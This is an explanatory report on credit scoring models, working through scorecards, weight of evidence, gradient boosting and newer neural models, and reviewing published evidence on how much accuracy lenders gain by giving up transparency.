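# Accuracy and transparency in credit scoring models: how large the trade-off is and how lenders handle it

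## Scorecards, default prediction and what transparency means

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Banks, card issuers and finance companies use these estimates to accept or refuse applicants, set interest rates and credit limits, and work out how much capital to hold against losses. The models try to predict default, a failure to repay as agreed, which usually means a payment 90 days or more overdue within a fixed period. A model's estimate of the chance of default is called the probability of default, or PD.

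The traditional model is the scorecard, a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability) written as a table of points. Newer machine learning methods, especially gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, often rank borrowers by risk more accurately. But a loan officer can't read several hundred trees the way they read a table, and a lender has to tell refused applicants why it refused them and convince a regulator that its model works. Lenders therefore need to know how much accuracy, if any, they lose by using a readable model, and researchers still disagree about this.

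### Learning from past loans

A lender starts with loans whose outcomes it already knows. For each one, it collects the facts it had on the day of the application and what happened afterwards. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of default as three missed payments in 12 months. The scores that credit bureaus sell cover a longer period, typically 18 to 24 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Lenders call the borrowers who defaulted "bads" and the others "goods".

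Default probabilities between 1% and 10% are common, so a few thousand loans picked at random may contain too few defaults ("bads") to learn from, and model builders oversample them. The Federal Reserve cites a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 bads. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter written for its examiners in 2007, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, puts the normal minimum at 1,000 goods, 1,000 bads and about 750 rejected applicants.

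The sample used to build a scorecard includes rejected applicants because accepted borrowers alone would over-represent the kind of people the old rules favoured. The lender never found out how the rejected applicants would have paid, so model builders assign them a presumed outcome, a procedure known as reject inference. It rests on assumptions that the lender mostly cannot test, since testing them would mean lending to people it expects to default.

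The builder can derive hundreds of characteristics from the credit record and the application form, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of recent credit enquiries. A finished model typically keeps only eight to fifteen, according to the Federal Reserve, partly because many characteristics overlap.

### A scorecard worked through

Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 good and 1,000 bad, and wants to use credit-card utilisation, which is the balance a person owes as a share of their credit limit. It sorts the borrowers into three ranges of utilisation.

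| Utilisation | Good | Bad | Default rate | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 5,000 | 200 | 3.8% | 1.02 | 24 |
| 30 to 80% | 3,000 | 500 | 14.3% | −0.41 | −9 |
| Over 80% | 1,000 | 300 | 23.1% | −0.99 | −23 |

The fifth column holds the weight of evidence (WoE), which compares where the good borrowers are with where the bad ones are:

WoE = ln (share of all goods in the range ÷ share of all bads in the range)

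The lowest range holds 5,000 of the 9,000 goods (55.6%) and 200 of the 1,000 bads (20%). The ratio is 2.78 and its natural logarithm is 1.02. In the middle range the shares are 33.3% and 50%, which gives −0.41, and in the top range 11.1% and 30%, which gives −0.99. A positive WoE means safer than average. (Some authors turn the fraction over, so that positive means riskier.)

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) explains what WoE measures by calculating it a second way, from the odds. The odds of being good are 25 to 1 in the lowest range and 9 to 1 in the whole population, and ln 25 − ln 9 is again 1.02. WoE is therefore the difference in log-odds between a range and the average borrower, and a WoE of zero means average risk. The paper also derives the standard error of WoE, which is the square root of (1/goods + 1/bads). For the lowest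 range, this is 0.07. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 bads, so the number of defaults limits the precision of the estimate even though the range contains 5,200 borrowers.

Builders decide whether to include a characteristic by calculating its information value. For each range, they multiply the difference between the two shares by the WoE, then add up the results. The information value here is 0.62, and du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that anything from 0.3 upwards is strong.

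The next step is the logistic regression, which combines the WoE values of all the chosen characteristics:

ln (odds of good) = a + b₁ × WoE₁ + b₂ × WoE₂ + …

PD = 1 ÷ (1 + odds of good)

If utilisation were the only characteristic in the model, its coefficient would be 1 and the formula would return the default rates in the table. In a real model the coefficient is usually lower, because people close to their card limits also tend to have missed payments and applied for more credit, and those characteristics already account for part of the risk. This example uses a coefficient of 0.8.

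Log-odds are awkward to work with, so lenders rescale them into points, commonly so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. One unit of log-odds is then worth 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9 points, and each range is worth 28.9 × 0.8 × WoE, which gives 24, −9 and −23 points. The best range is worth 47 points more than the worst, which means its odds are about five times better. In the raw data they are seven and a half times better (25 to 1 against 3.3 to 1), and the difference comes from the coefficient of 0.8.

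The scale also needs an anchor, and *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) sets 500 points equal to odds of 50 to 1. With the constant a set at the population's log-odds, an applicant who is average in everything except utilisation starts from 451 points. Low utilisation brings the total to 475 points, with a PD of about 5%. Utilisation between 30% and 80% gives 442 points and a PD of about 13%, and utilisation above 80% gives 428 points and a PD of about 20%.

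### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off is the score below which the lender refuses credit. Each lender sets its own by weighing extra approvals against extra losses. That decision depends on the default rate among the extra borrowers a lower cut-off would admit, not the average across all accepted borrowers. For example, a lender that ranks applicants by utilisation alone, earns $100 on each good borrower and loses $700 on each bad one would break even at a PD of 12.5%. Accepting only the lowest utilisation range would mean approving 52% of applicants and earning $360,000. Accepting the middle range as well would raise approvals to 87%, and the bad rate among all accepted borrowers would be 8%, still below break-even. But the 3,500 added borrowers would default at a rate of 14.3%, and lending to them would lose $50,000.

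Ranking applicants correctly is enough for some purposes, such as approving the best 60%. Anything involving money needs the PDs to be calibrated, meaning that they match the default rates that follow. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average PD of 5%, about five should default within the year. The FDIC chapter warns that most scores, on their own, do little more than rank, and that two banks can see different default rates at the same credit bureau score.

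### Reading, checking and giving reasons

Bücker and colleagues print a complete scorecard in their appendix, which shows what reading one involves. They built it from 10,459 anonymised records of applicants for a credit line secured on their home, a dataset released by the scoring company FICO. One of its 16 characteristics is utilisation. As one would expect, points fall as utilisation rises: 8 below about 26%, −3 up to about 59% and −13 above that.

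Another row looks odd because applicants with 12 or 13 card-type accounts carrying a balance lose 25 points, while those with more than 13 lose only 9. Each of these ranges covers about 1% of the sample, so the difference may well be noise, and a careful reviewer would ask why the builders had not merged them. Anyone can find this oddity by reading down the column. The builders did merge two ranges by hand for the time since a borrower's last missed payment, because the risk did not move steadily in one direction and the rules of the competition for which FICO had released the data required a steady trend.

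The same table shows why an applicant was refused. Bücker and colleagues compare the applicant's points for each characteristic with the sample average. In the worked example, the average for utilisation is about 6 points, and an applicant with 85% utilisation is 29 points below it. If no other characteristic has a bigger shortfall, high utilisation is the main reason for the refusal. This requires no estimation because the score is the sum of the points.

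However, a scorecard's simplicity limits what it can represent. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that 85% utilisation gets the same WoE in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears. The regression adjusts the weight of utilisation overall, but not for each borrower. A plain scorecard therefore cannot capture any difference in how much risk high utilisation signals in the two files.

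### How logistic regression became the standard

Statistical scoring goes back to 1941, when the economist David Durand applied discriminant analysis, an earlier technique for separating two groups, to instalment loans. Large retailers and finance companies took up scoring in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers used it. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, say logistic regression became dominant in the 1990s because it produces probabilities, its coefficients have a direct meaning, and regulators accepted scorecards built from WoE.

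Bücker and colleagues explain that lenders have kept using logistic regression because auditors know how to read a linear model, staff can monitor it one variable at a time, and the lender can break a refusal down into each variable's contribution. None of these reasons concerns predictive accuracy, and some are partly habit. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) still describes logistic regression and its close relatives as dominant in PD modelling.

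### Measuring how well a model predicts

The percentage of correct predictions is close to useless as a measure here. In the worked example, even the riskiest range has a default rate of only 23%, so a rule that predicts default only when its probability exceeds 50% will never predict one. That rule is 90% accurate but finds no defaulters. A rule that flags everybody above 80% utilisation finds 300 of the 1,000 defaulters but is only 83% accurate, because it also flags 1,000 people who repaid. With a default rate of 2%, approving everyone would be 98% accurate.

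Lenders and researchers mostly use the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For utilisation alone, the defaulter is in the riskier range in 54.4% of such pairs and both people are in the same range in 31.1%, so the AUC is 0.544 plus half of 0.311, or 0.70.

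The Gini coefficient, also called the accuracy ratio, rescales the AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, which gives 0.40 here. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, describes it as the probability of ranking the pair correctly minus the probability of ranking it the wrong way round (0.544 − 0.144 in the example). Readers comparing studies need to check which measure each one reports, since a gain of 0.02 in AUC is a gain of 0.04 in Gini.

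The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap, at any single cut-off, between the share of bads and the share of goods that fall on the risky side. With a cut-off at 30% utilisation, 80% of the bads and 44.4% of the goods lie above it, a gap of 35.6 percentage points. With a cut-off at 80% utilisation, the gap is only 18.9 points, so the KS is 35.6.

AUC, Gini and KS depend only on the order of the borrowers. The Brier score also depends on the size of the predictions. It is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and lower is better. A PD of 20% gives a squared difference of 0.64 if the borrower defaults and 0.04 if not. Using the three default rates in the table as PDs gives a Brier score of 0.085, compared with 0.090 for using no model and predicting 10% for everybody. Doubling all three PDs leaves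 the AUC at 0.70 but raises the Brier score to 0.100, which is worse than using no model.

The Basel Committee, which sets international bank capital standards, cautions in its 2005 *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* against treating the Brier score as a pure test of calibration, because the score also reflects how well the model separates borrowers. The Committee prefers AUC and Gini, largely because their confidence intervals are easy to compute. Those intervals can be wide when the sample contains few defaults. For a true AUC of 0.75, the Committee's upper bound on the width of a 95% interval is 0.17 with 100 defaults, 0.076 with 500 and 0.024 with 5,000. Testing two models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but a lead of 0.01 in AUC on a small dataset is still weak evidence that one model is better.

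Calibration is harder to test because defaults cluster in recessions. A bad year can push default rates above the predictions even when the model is sound. In 2005 the Committee concluded that no really powerful test of calibration existed.

### Who needs to understand the model

"Transparency" covers several needs, and a lender can satisfy one of them while failing another.

An applicant who is turned down wants to know why, and in many countries the lender has a legal duty to explain. The explanation requires a few specific, true statements about that one decision, and seeing the full scorecard would not help much. Although a scorecard is readable in principle, applicants rarely get to see one because scoring companies keep the details of their models confidential.

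The validator needs far more. Validation is the independent check, inside a bank, that a model is sound and fit for its use, and the FDIC chapter divides it into three jobs: assessing the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Outcomes take a year or more to arrive, so a good deal rests on the monitoring. Suppose the share of applicants above 80% utilisation rises from 13% to 25% while the share below 30% falls from 52% to 40%. With a scorecard the validator can work out straight away that the average score drops by about 6 points, and which row caused it. The population stability index, the usual alarm for such shifts, comes to 0.11, just past the 0.10 that Sudjianto and Burakov's 2025 paper treats as significant. (They also prove that it is the information value formula, with "then" and "now" in place of good and bad.)

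FDIC examiners review samples of a bank's own validation work rather than validating its models themselves, and they expect management to understand the models thoroughly. Supervisors have to be satisfied that applicants get honest reasons and that the validator's tests are genuine. They also have to watch for PDs that are too low, because a bank that uses internal models to set its capital would then hold too little. For that reason, the international capital rules known as Basel II require such banks to compare predicted PDs with actual default rates for each grade.

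There are two ways to meet these needs. One is an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read and check. The scorecard is the classic example. The −23 points for high utilisation are part of the calculation that produced the score, so the explanation always matches the model. The other is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. Many of these methods work on any model because they only feed in inputs and record the outputs, so a bank can use them to compare a scorecard with a boosted model. But because the explanation is separate from the model, somebody has to check that the two agree.

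Bücker and colleagues conclude from their case study that post hoc tools can make complex models about as interpretable as a scorecard. Kanziga and colleagues are more cautious, citing evidence that such explanations can change materially when the input data change only slightly. This is a particular worry when the explanation goes into a refusal letter.

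## Why complex models predict default better and are harder to check

A gradient boosting model adds up numbers, as a scorecard does, but each number comes from a small decision tree, which sorts borrowers with a few yes-or-no tests. Because one tree can test several characteristics, a boosted model can pick up patterns that a plain scorecard misses, though this flexibility also makes it harder to check.

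### Gradient boosting step by step

Of the 10,000 borrowers in the worked scorecard, 1,000 defaulted, so a boosting model trained on them starts by giving everyone the base rate, a PD of 10%. Like logistic regression, boosting works in log-odds, but here they are the log-odds of default, so a higher number means more risk. A PD of 10% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20.

The algorithm then needs a measure of how wrong these predictions are. For a yes-or-no outcome it normally uses the logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises too:

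loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln (1 − p)]

Here p is the PD, and y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. A defaulter with a PD of 50% adds 0.7 to the loss and a defaulter with a PD of 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Two derivatives of the loss with respect to the log-odds, which *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* writes out, determine which way to move each prediction and how far:

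g = p − y

h = p × (1 − p)

The first derivative, g, is the prediction error. In the first round it is −0.9 for every defaulter and 0.1 for everyone else. The second derivative, h, measures how quickly the error changes as the log-odds change, and it starts at 0.09 for everyone.

Next, the algorithm fits a small tree to these errors. Suppose the tree makes a single split, at 30% utilisation. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give the amount that each of the resulting groups, or leaves, should add to the log-odds:

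leaf value = −(sum of g) ÷ (sum of h + λ)

λ is a penalty, set to zero for now. The low-utilisation leaf holds 5,000 goods with an error of 0.1 each and 200 bads with an error of −0.9 each, so its errors sum to 320. Its h values sum to 468, and the leaf value is −320 ÷ 468, or −0.68. The other leaf has 4,000 goods and 800 bads, and its value is 320 ÷ 432, or +0.74.

To find the split, the algorithm tries every possible cut on every characteristic and keeps the one with the largest estimated fall in the loss:

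gain = ½ [G₁² ÷ (H₁ + λ) + G₂² ÷ (H₂ + λ) − G² ÷ (H + λ)] − γ

G and H are the sums of g and h, first for each of the two new leaves and then for the group before the split, and γ is a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. With γ set to zero, splitting at 30% utilisation gives a gain of 228 and splitting at 80% gives 142, so the tree splits at 30%.

The algorithm adds only a fraction of each leaf value, say a tenth, so that later trees can improve the fit. The log-odds move to −2.27 and −2.12, and the PDs to 9.4% and 10.7%. The true default rates in the two leaves are 3.8% and 16.7%, so most of the error remains. The algorithm recalculates g and h, fits another tree to the remaining error, adds a tenth of the new leaf values, and repeats. Fifty trees with this same split would bring both PDs to within 0.1 percentage points of the true rates, although in practice later trees would split on other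 characteristics.

The penalty λ matters mostly in small leaves. Without it, a leaf with ten borrowers, three of whom defaulted, would have a value of 2.2 in the first round. Setting λ to 1 cuts that to about 1.05 but hardly changes the value of the leaf with 5,200 borrowers. Chen and Guestrin also build each tree from a random subset of the columns, which further reduces the risk that the model fits noise.

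Boosting starts out close to a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a leaf value in the first tree approximates the WoE of its group, with the sign reversed in the convention used here. The approximation is rough in this example (−0.68 against a WoE of 1.02), and later trees close the gap. The two methods differ more once a tree tests more than one characteristic.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

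Complex models predict default better partly because they can fit curved relationships between a characteristic and default risk. In a logistic regression on raw numbers, each extra unit of a characteristic multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, though the true effect often varies. A scorecard already allows for this by dividing each characteristic into ranges, so boosting improves on a well-built scorecard here only by using finer cut-points.

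Interactions are a more serious limitation for the scorecard. An interaction exists when the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Suppose a lender has four equally large groups of borrowers:

| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Adding the separate effects | Regression fitted to all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long credit file | 2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| High utilisation, long file | 10% | 10% | 7.8% |
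| Low utilisation, short file | 10% | 10% | 7.8% |
| High utilisation, short file | 12% | 38% | 14.2% |

High utilisation alone raises the probability of default (PD) from 2% to 10%, and so does a short file alone. Each therefore raises the log-odds of default by 1.69, from −3.89 to −2.20. Of borrowers with both, 12% default. If the two effects added up, these borrowers would have log-odds of −3.89 + 1.69 + 1.69, or about −0.50, which is a PD of 38%.

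A regression without an interaction wouldn't predict 38% for the fourth group, because it has to fit all four groups at once. The last column shows the resulting compromise. The largest relative error is for the safest borrowers, whose predicted PD is twice the true rate. The rarer the fourth group is, the less it influences the fit and the closer its predicted PD gets to 38%.

A tree that splits on utilisation and then on file length has four leaves, one for each group, and repeated boosting brings each leaf's prediction to its group's default rate. Both splits have to be in the same tree, because a sum of trees that each split on one characteristic is still additive and would make the same errors as the regression.

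An analyst can also fix this by hand. Adding a term that applies only to borrowers with both characteristics, with a coefficient of −1.49, gives exactly 12%. Separate scorecards for long and short files also work, with high utilisation adding 1.69 to the log-odds for long files and 0.20 for short ones. The hard part is finding the pairs of characteristics that need such a correction. Fifteen characteristics form 105 pairs, which an analyst could examine, but a few hundred form tens of thousands. Boosting automates that search, so its advantage should be smaller when the scorecard's builders already know their portfolio well.

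Boosted models can also use many weak features. If a characteristic helps predict default for only a small group of borrowers, a boosted model can use it in a few leaves without changing the rest, whereas a scorecard builder would probably drop it. It is less clear how much accuracy this adds. On loans from the online lender Lending Club, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports that readable models with ten features performed nearly as well as XGBoost with the full set, which was almost nine times larger.

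Missing data can be informative too. The field for months since the last missed payment is blank for someone who has never missed one, which suggests lower risk, while a blank income field may suggest higher risk. At each split, XGBoost tries sending borrowers with missing values in either direction and keeps the direction with the larger gain as the default. A scorecard can have a row for missing values, but someone has to create it, and it gives the same points to every borrower missing that value.

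### Neural networks, pretrained models and raw transactions

A neural network combines its inputs in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and puts each sum through a simple curve. Training adjusts all the weights together in small steps, whereas boosting adds one tree at a time. On ordinary tables of borrower characteristics, neural networks have rarely beaten boosting. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first network built at the digital bank Nubank did much worse than the bank's boosted model on the same 291 features. After the team changed how the network encoded numbers and restrained its weights, its AUC was 0.08% higher than the boosted model's, which is effectively a tie.

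Pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN, are a newer kind of neural network. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. The developers generate millions of artificial tables, most of them from randomly chosen cause-and-effect rules. For each table, the network is given the outcomes of some rows and has to predict the rest. A lender can then supply its own past loans as worked examples, along with a batch of new applicants, and the network returns PDs in a single pass. The network isn't trained on the lender's data in the usual sense, because its weights don't change.

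The first TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows, and TabPFN-3, from 2026, can handle a million. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, it scored slightly higher than the best boosted model (an average AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 on 14 default datasets), and its lead was larger when defaults were very rare. A plausible explanation is that patterns learned in pretraining make up for the lack of evidence, but Baesens and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't establish the mechanism.

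Other models use different input data. Lenders usually reduce a bank account to summaries, such as average monthly spending, before giving the data to a model. Nubank's nuFormer model processes the individual transactions instead. It turns each one into a short series of symbols for the direction of the payment, the amount (in one of 21 bands), the month, the day, the weekday and the text of the description. Nubank first trains the network to predict the next symbol, much as a language model predicts the next word. It then trains the network further to predict default, jointly with a second network that handles the tabular features.

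Nubank uses nuFormer for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers, and reports a relative gain of 1.25% in AUC over its boosted model without new data sources. The tabular features still matter. In a test on a smaller sample, they predicted default better on their own than transactions did, and the two together did best.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Revolut, another digital bank, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades and activity in the app. The network learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the record. It summarises each customer's whole history as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which an ordinary logistic regression can use to predict default. Revolut publishes only relative gains over an internal baseline, so outsiders can't judge how strong that baseline was.

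That final logistic regression is hard to interpret, even though it is as linear as a scorecard, because its inputs are at least 192 numbers with no name or meaning that a credit officer could question. Wu and Huang (2026) make this objection to embeddings in *CADENCE* and propose a different use of transaction histories. Their network forecasts when a business will next make or receive each regular payment, and how large it will be. It gives the default model quantities such as the probability that the payment arrives, which staff can later compare with the bank account. Wu and Huang work for Slope, the lender that built the system. Their approach makes only the inputs readable, so the default model still needs its own checks.

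### What becomes harder to check

The most basic difficulty in checking a complex model is that a characteristic no longer has fixed points. In the four-group example, high utilisation lowers the score by 49 points for a borrower with a long file and by 6 for one with a short file, on the scale of the worked scorecard. A lender could print both numbers if the model had only two characteristics, but a model with 300 trees of eight leaves each has 2,400 leaf values, and every applicant's score combines 300 of them.

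XGBoost can rank features by how much each one improves the fit, how many borrowers its splits affect or how often the trees use it. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* points out that none of these measures gives the direction of a feature's effect. A validator could learn that utilisation is the most important feature but not whether higher utilisation raises or lowers the PD. Monitoring is also harder. When the mix of applicants changes, the validator can rescore them and see how the average score moves, but needs a separate method to work out which characteristic moved it.

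Pretrained tabular models complicate this further, because the PD depends on the example loans as well as on the applicant. If the lender replaces some of the examples, the same applicant can get a different PD from the same network. Baesens and colleagues argue that validators therefore have to examine the pretrained network, the lender's examples and the combined system, and repeat the work when the supplier updates the network. They also found that TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets. Its average error was 1.42 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression. Lenders can recalibrate a model's PDs, but Baesens and colleagues list as an open question whether this works reliably with few defaults, which is where these models have their biggest advantage.

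#### Risk that falls where it should rise

Most credit officers would expect a higher debt burden to mean higher risk. The basic boosting algorithm doesn't enforce this, and Koklev (2025) warns in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that complex models can violate such economic intuition. Sometimes the cause is chance. If a leaf contains 40 heavily indebted borrowers who all repaid, the model may lower the estimated probability of default for similar applicants.

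But the pattern can also be real. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a pattern into simulated credit files. For an applicant with a one-year-old file and no account 60 or more days late, the odds of default fall by about 14% as utilisation rises from zero to 38%, and then start to increase. For an applicant whose file is many years old, the odds increase throughout as utilisation rises.

In a scorecard, a reviewer can spot an odd row and look up how many borrowers it is based on. In a boosted model, the dip may exist only for certain combinations of characteristics, and a chart of the average effect can hide it. Even a reviewer who finds the dip can't tell from the model alone whether it is noise. A monotonicity constraint would remove the dip even if it were real, as it is in this simulation.

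#### Credit shared among overlapping inputs

When inputs overlap, as missed payments, credit enquiries and high utilisation do, there is no single correct measure of how much each contributed to a prediction. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with the extreme case of two identical indicators of missed payments. Whichever indicator is considered first accounts for the entire effect. Removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other carries the same information.

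Averaging over both orders, the principle behind SHAP, splits the effect equally between the two indicators. This can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose missed payments raise an applicant's log-odds by 0.8 and high utilisation raises them by 0.5. If two indicators record the missed payments, each counts for 0.4, and high utilisation becomes the main reason.

Boosting adds an element of chance, because when two columns would produce almost the same gain, the choice between them can depend on which columns the tree happened to draw. Retraining could then shift importance from one column to the other while the PDs barely change. Overlapping columns also make logistic regression coefficients unstable, but a scorecard has few enough characteristics that its builder can find and remove most of the duplicates.

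Matching predictions are weak evidence that two models work the same way. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites an example from Anders and colleagues (2020), who compared two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every record in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

#### Equally accurate models, different decisions

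Models with the same accuracy can also score individuals differently. In the four-group example, borrowers with only high utilisation and borrowers with only a short file both default at a rate of 10%. One model might put their PDs at 9.9% and 10.1%, and another might reverse them. A lender that approves half of all applicants would take the safest group plus whichever of these two groups has the lower predicted PD. With either model, 6% of approved borrowers default and the AUC is the same, but half of all applicants get a different decision depending on which model the lender uses.

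Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty for lenders as a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from Black and colleagues (2022), because an applicant can reasonably object to a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much similarly accurate models disagree about each person. A developer trains many models, keeps those whose accuracy is within a set margin of the best, and counts how many approve the applicant and how many refuse. The conflict ratio is the share of models on the minority side. If 120 models approve an applicant and 80 refuse, the ratio is 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, when the models split evenly.

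One experiment compared several ways of producing models, using US survey data to predict whether a person had a job. Training 253 decision trees with different settings on the same 7,000 people revealed the least disagreement between models, and resampling the training data for each tree revealed much more. A bank that only changes its model settings and random seeds would therefore probably underestimate how much its models can disagree. The experiment is less useful for estimating how common such disagreements are, because it accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which scored 77.6%. Few lenders would treat models that far apart in accuracy as interchangeable.

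Results from another field suggest that disagreement between similarly accurate models can be modest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Many performed about equally well, and they agreed on individuals far more often than the worst-case theory guarantees. These were interpretable models with different coefficients, so a lender can't avoid such disagreement just by using a scorecard, although a more flexible model probably has more versions that perform about equally well.

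Singh and Castillo found that giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models effectively remedied arbitrary differences. The same policy would be costly for a lender, because using the lowest of several default probabilities would understate expected losses. The lender would have to recalibrate the results before using them to set prices or capital.

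## How large the accuracy gain is

In published comparisons, complex models beat logistic regression by between 0.003 and 0.2 in AUC. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison, especially how well they built the logistic regression, how many defaults they had in their data, and whether they tested the models on later loans.

### Early benchmarks

In a standard reference, *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015), Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight real credit datasets. Their work updated a 2003 study of 17 methods.

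In an early version of the paper, Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 45 comparisons in consumer credit and found the evidence thin. The median study used one dataset with 959 borrowers. Only ten studies reported an AUC, and only 17 tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Most relied on the same two public datasets, one of which, German Credit, has 1,000 borrowers. Many also proposed a new method and compared it with a few older ones, which favours the new method because its inventors know it best and may have spent more time tuning it.

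Baesens and colleagues cite the 2015 benchmark as one of the broad comparisons that made combinations of decision trees the standard that new methods are measured against. But the benchmark came out a year before the XGBoost paper and long before pretrained tabular models, so a lender choosing a model now needs newer evidence.

### Head-to-head results

Two of the newer comparisons use fairly small samples. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (Cristescu and Giordano, 2025) uses a public dataset of home equity loans, and *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) uses applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, cited in the previous section for its TabPFN-3 results, covers 33 methods and 14 datasets.

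Other studies used large private datasets. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues, 2021) used records from the Polish Credit Bureau. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), written for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, combined US credit bureau records with bank account data. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) studied customers of the Danish bank Nykredit. The table also includes Nubank's transaction model, nuFormer, although its baseline was already a boosted model.

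| Study | Data and test | Baseline and its AUC | Complex model and its AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cristescu and Giordano | 3,364 home equity loans, 300 defaults; one split that ignores dates | Logistic regression, 0.768 | XGBoost, 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Alcarva | 20,000 applications, 15.2% default rate | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | 0.058 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 datasets with 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers; five-fold cross-validation | Logistic regression, 0.715 | TabPFN-3, 0.764 | 0.050 |
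| Baesens and colleagues | Same | Logistic regression, 0.715 | CatBoost, 0.750 | 0.035 |
| Biecek and colleagues | Over 5 million records from lending companies; tested on the last three months | Plain logistic regression, 0.80 | Gradient boosting, 0.835 | 0.035 |
| Biecek and colleagues | Same | Logistic regression on WoE values, 0.82 | Gradient boosting, 0.835 | 0.015 |
| Zhao and Cochran | US credit bureau data on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019; tested on held-back months | Logistic regression, 0.865 | XGBoost, 0.883 | 0.018 |
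| Brunholm and colleagues | 129,789 bank customers; tested on 177,338 from later years | Logistic regression, 0.882 | XGBoost, 0.885 | 0.003 |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 203 million training records; tested on a separate period | Gradient boosting | nuFormer | About 0.01 |

CatBoost is another version of gradient boosting. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the borrowers into five parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other four. The Polish figures are Gini coefficients converted to AUC. Nubank's relative gain of 1.25% is an absolute gain of about 0.01 for any baseline AUC between 0.7 and 0.85.

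The widest gap comes from the smallest dataset. Cristescu and Giordano's best model, a random forest (an average of many large, independently built decision trees), reached an AUC of 0.98. Their test set could include only some of the 300 defaulters, so all of these AUCs are imprecise.

Cristescu and Giordano also dropped every loan with a missing field. About 20% of the 5,960 loans in the full dataset had defaulted, compared with 9% of the loans they kept, which means that about 34% of the dropped loans had defaulted. A missing field was therefore a strong warning sign, and none of their models could use it. They also added synthetic defaulters by interpolating between real ones, and they acknowledge that this technique can lead to results that generalise poorly. For these reasons, the study is not good evidence that a lender would see a gain of 0.17.

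Alcarva used a much better sample, with about 3,000 defaults, but the baseline, a logistic regression, looks weak. The default rate was 15.2%, so predicting 15.2% for everybody would give a Brier score of 0.129. The regression scored 0.162, which is worse. Poor calibration doesn't lower the AUC by itself, but it suggests that this regression was less refined than a finished scorecard.

Alcarva's neural network also treated applicants less evenly than logistic regression did. A disadvantaged group received favourable outcomes at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants with logistic regression and 0.58 times with the network. A training method that raised this ratio to 0.84 had an AUC of 0.765, which kept roughly half of the AUC gain over logistic regression.

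The averages from Baesens and colleagues are more informative because they don't depend on a single dataset. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets and beat CatBoost on 13. Its lead over CatBoost is small enough that they estimate only a 57% probability that the difference is practically meaningful, which they define as more than 0.01. In a separate test based on rankings, they couldn't distinguish CatBoost from logistic regression, but such a test has little power with only 14 datasets. The datasets also have an average default rate of 22%, well above that of most loan books.

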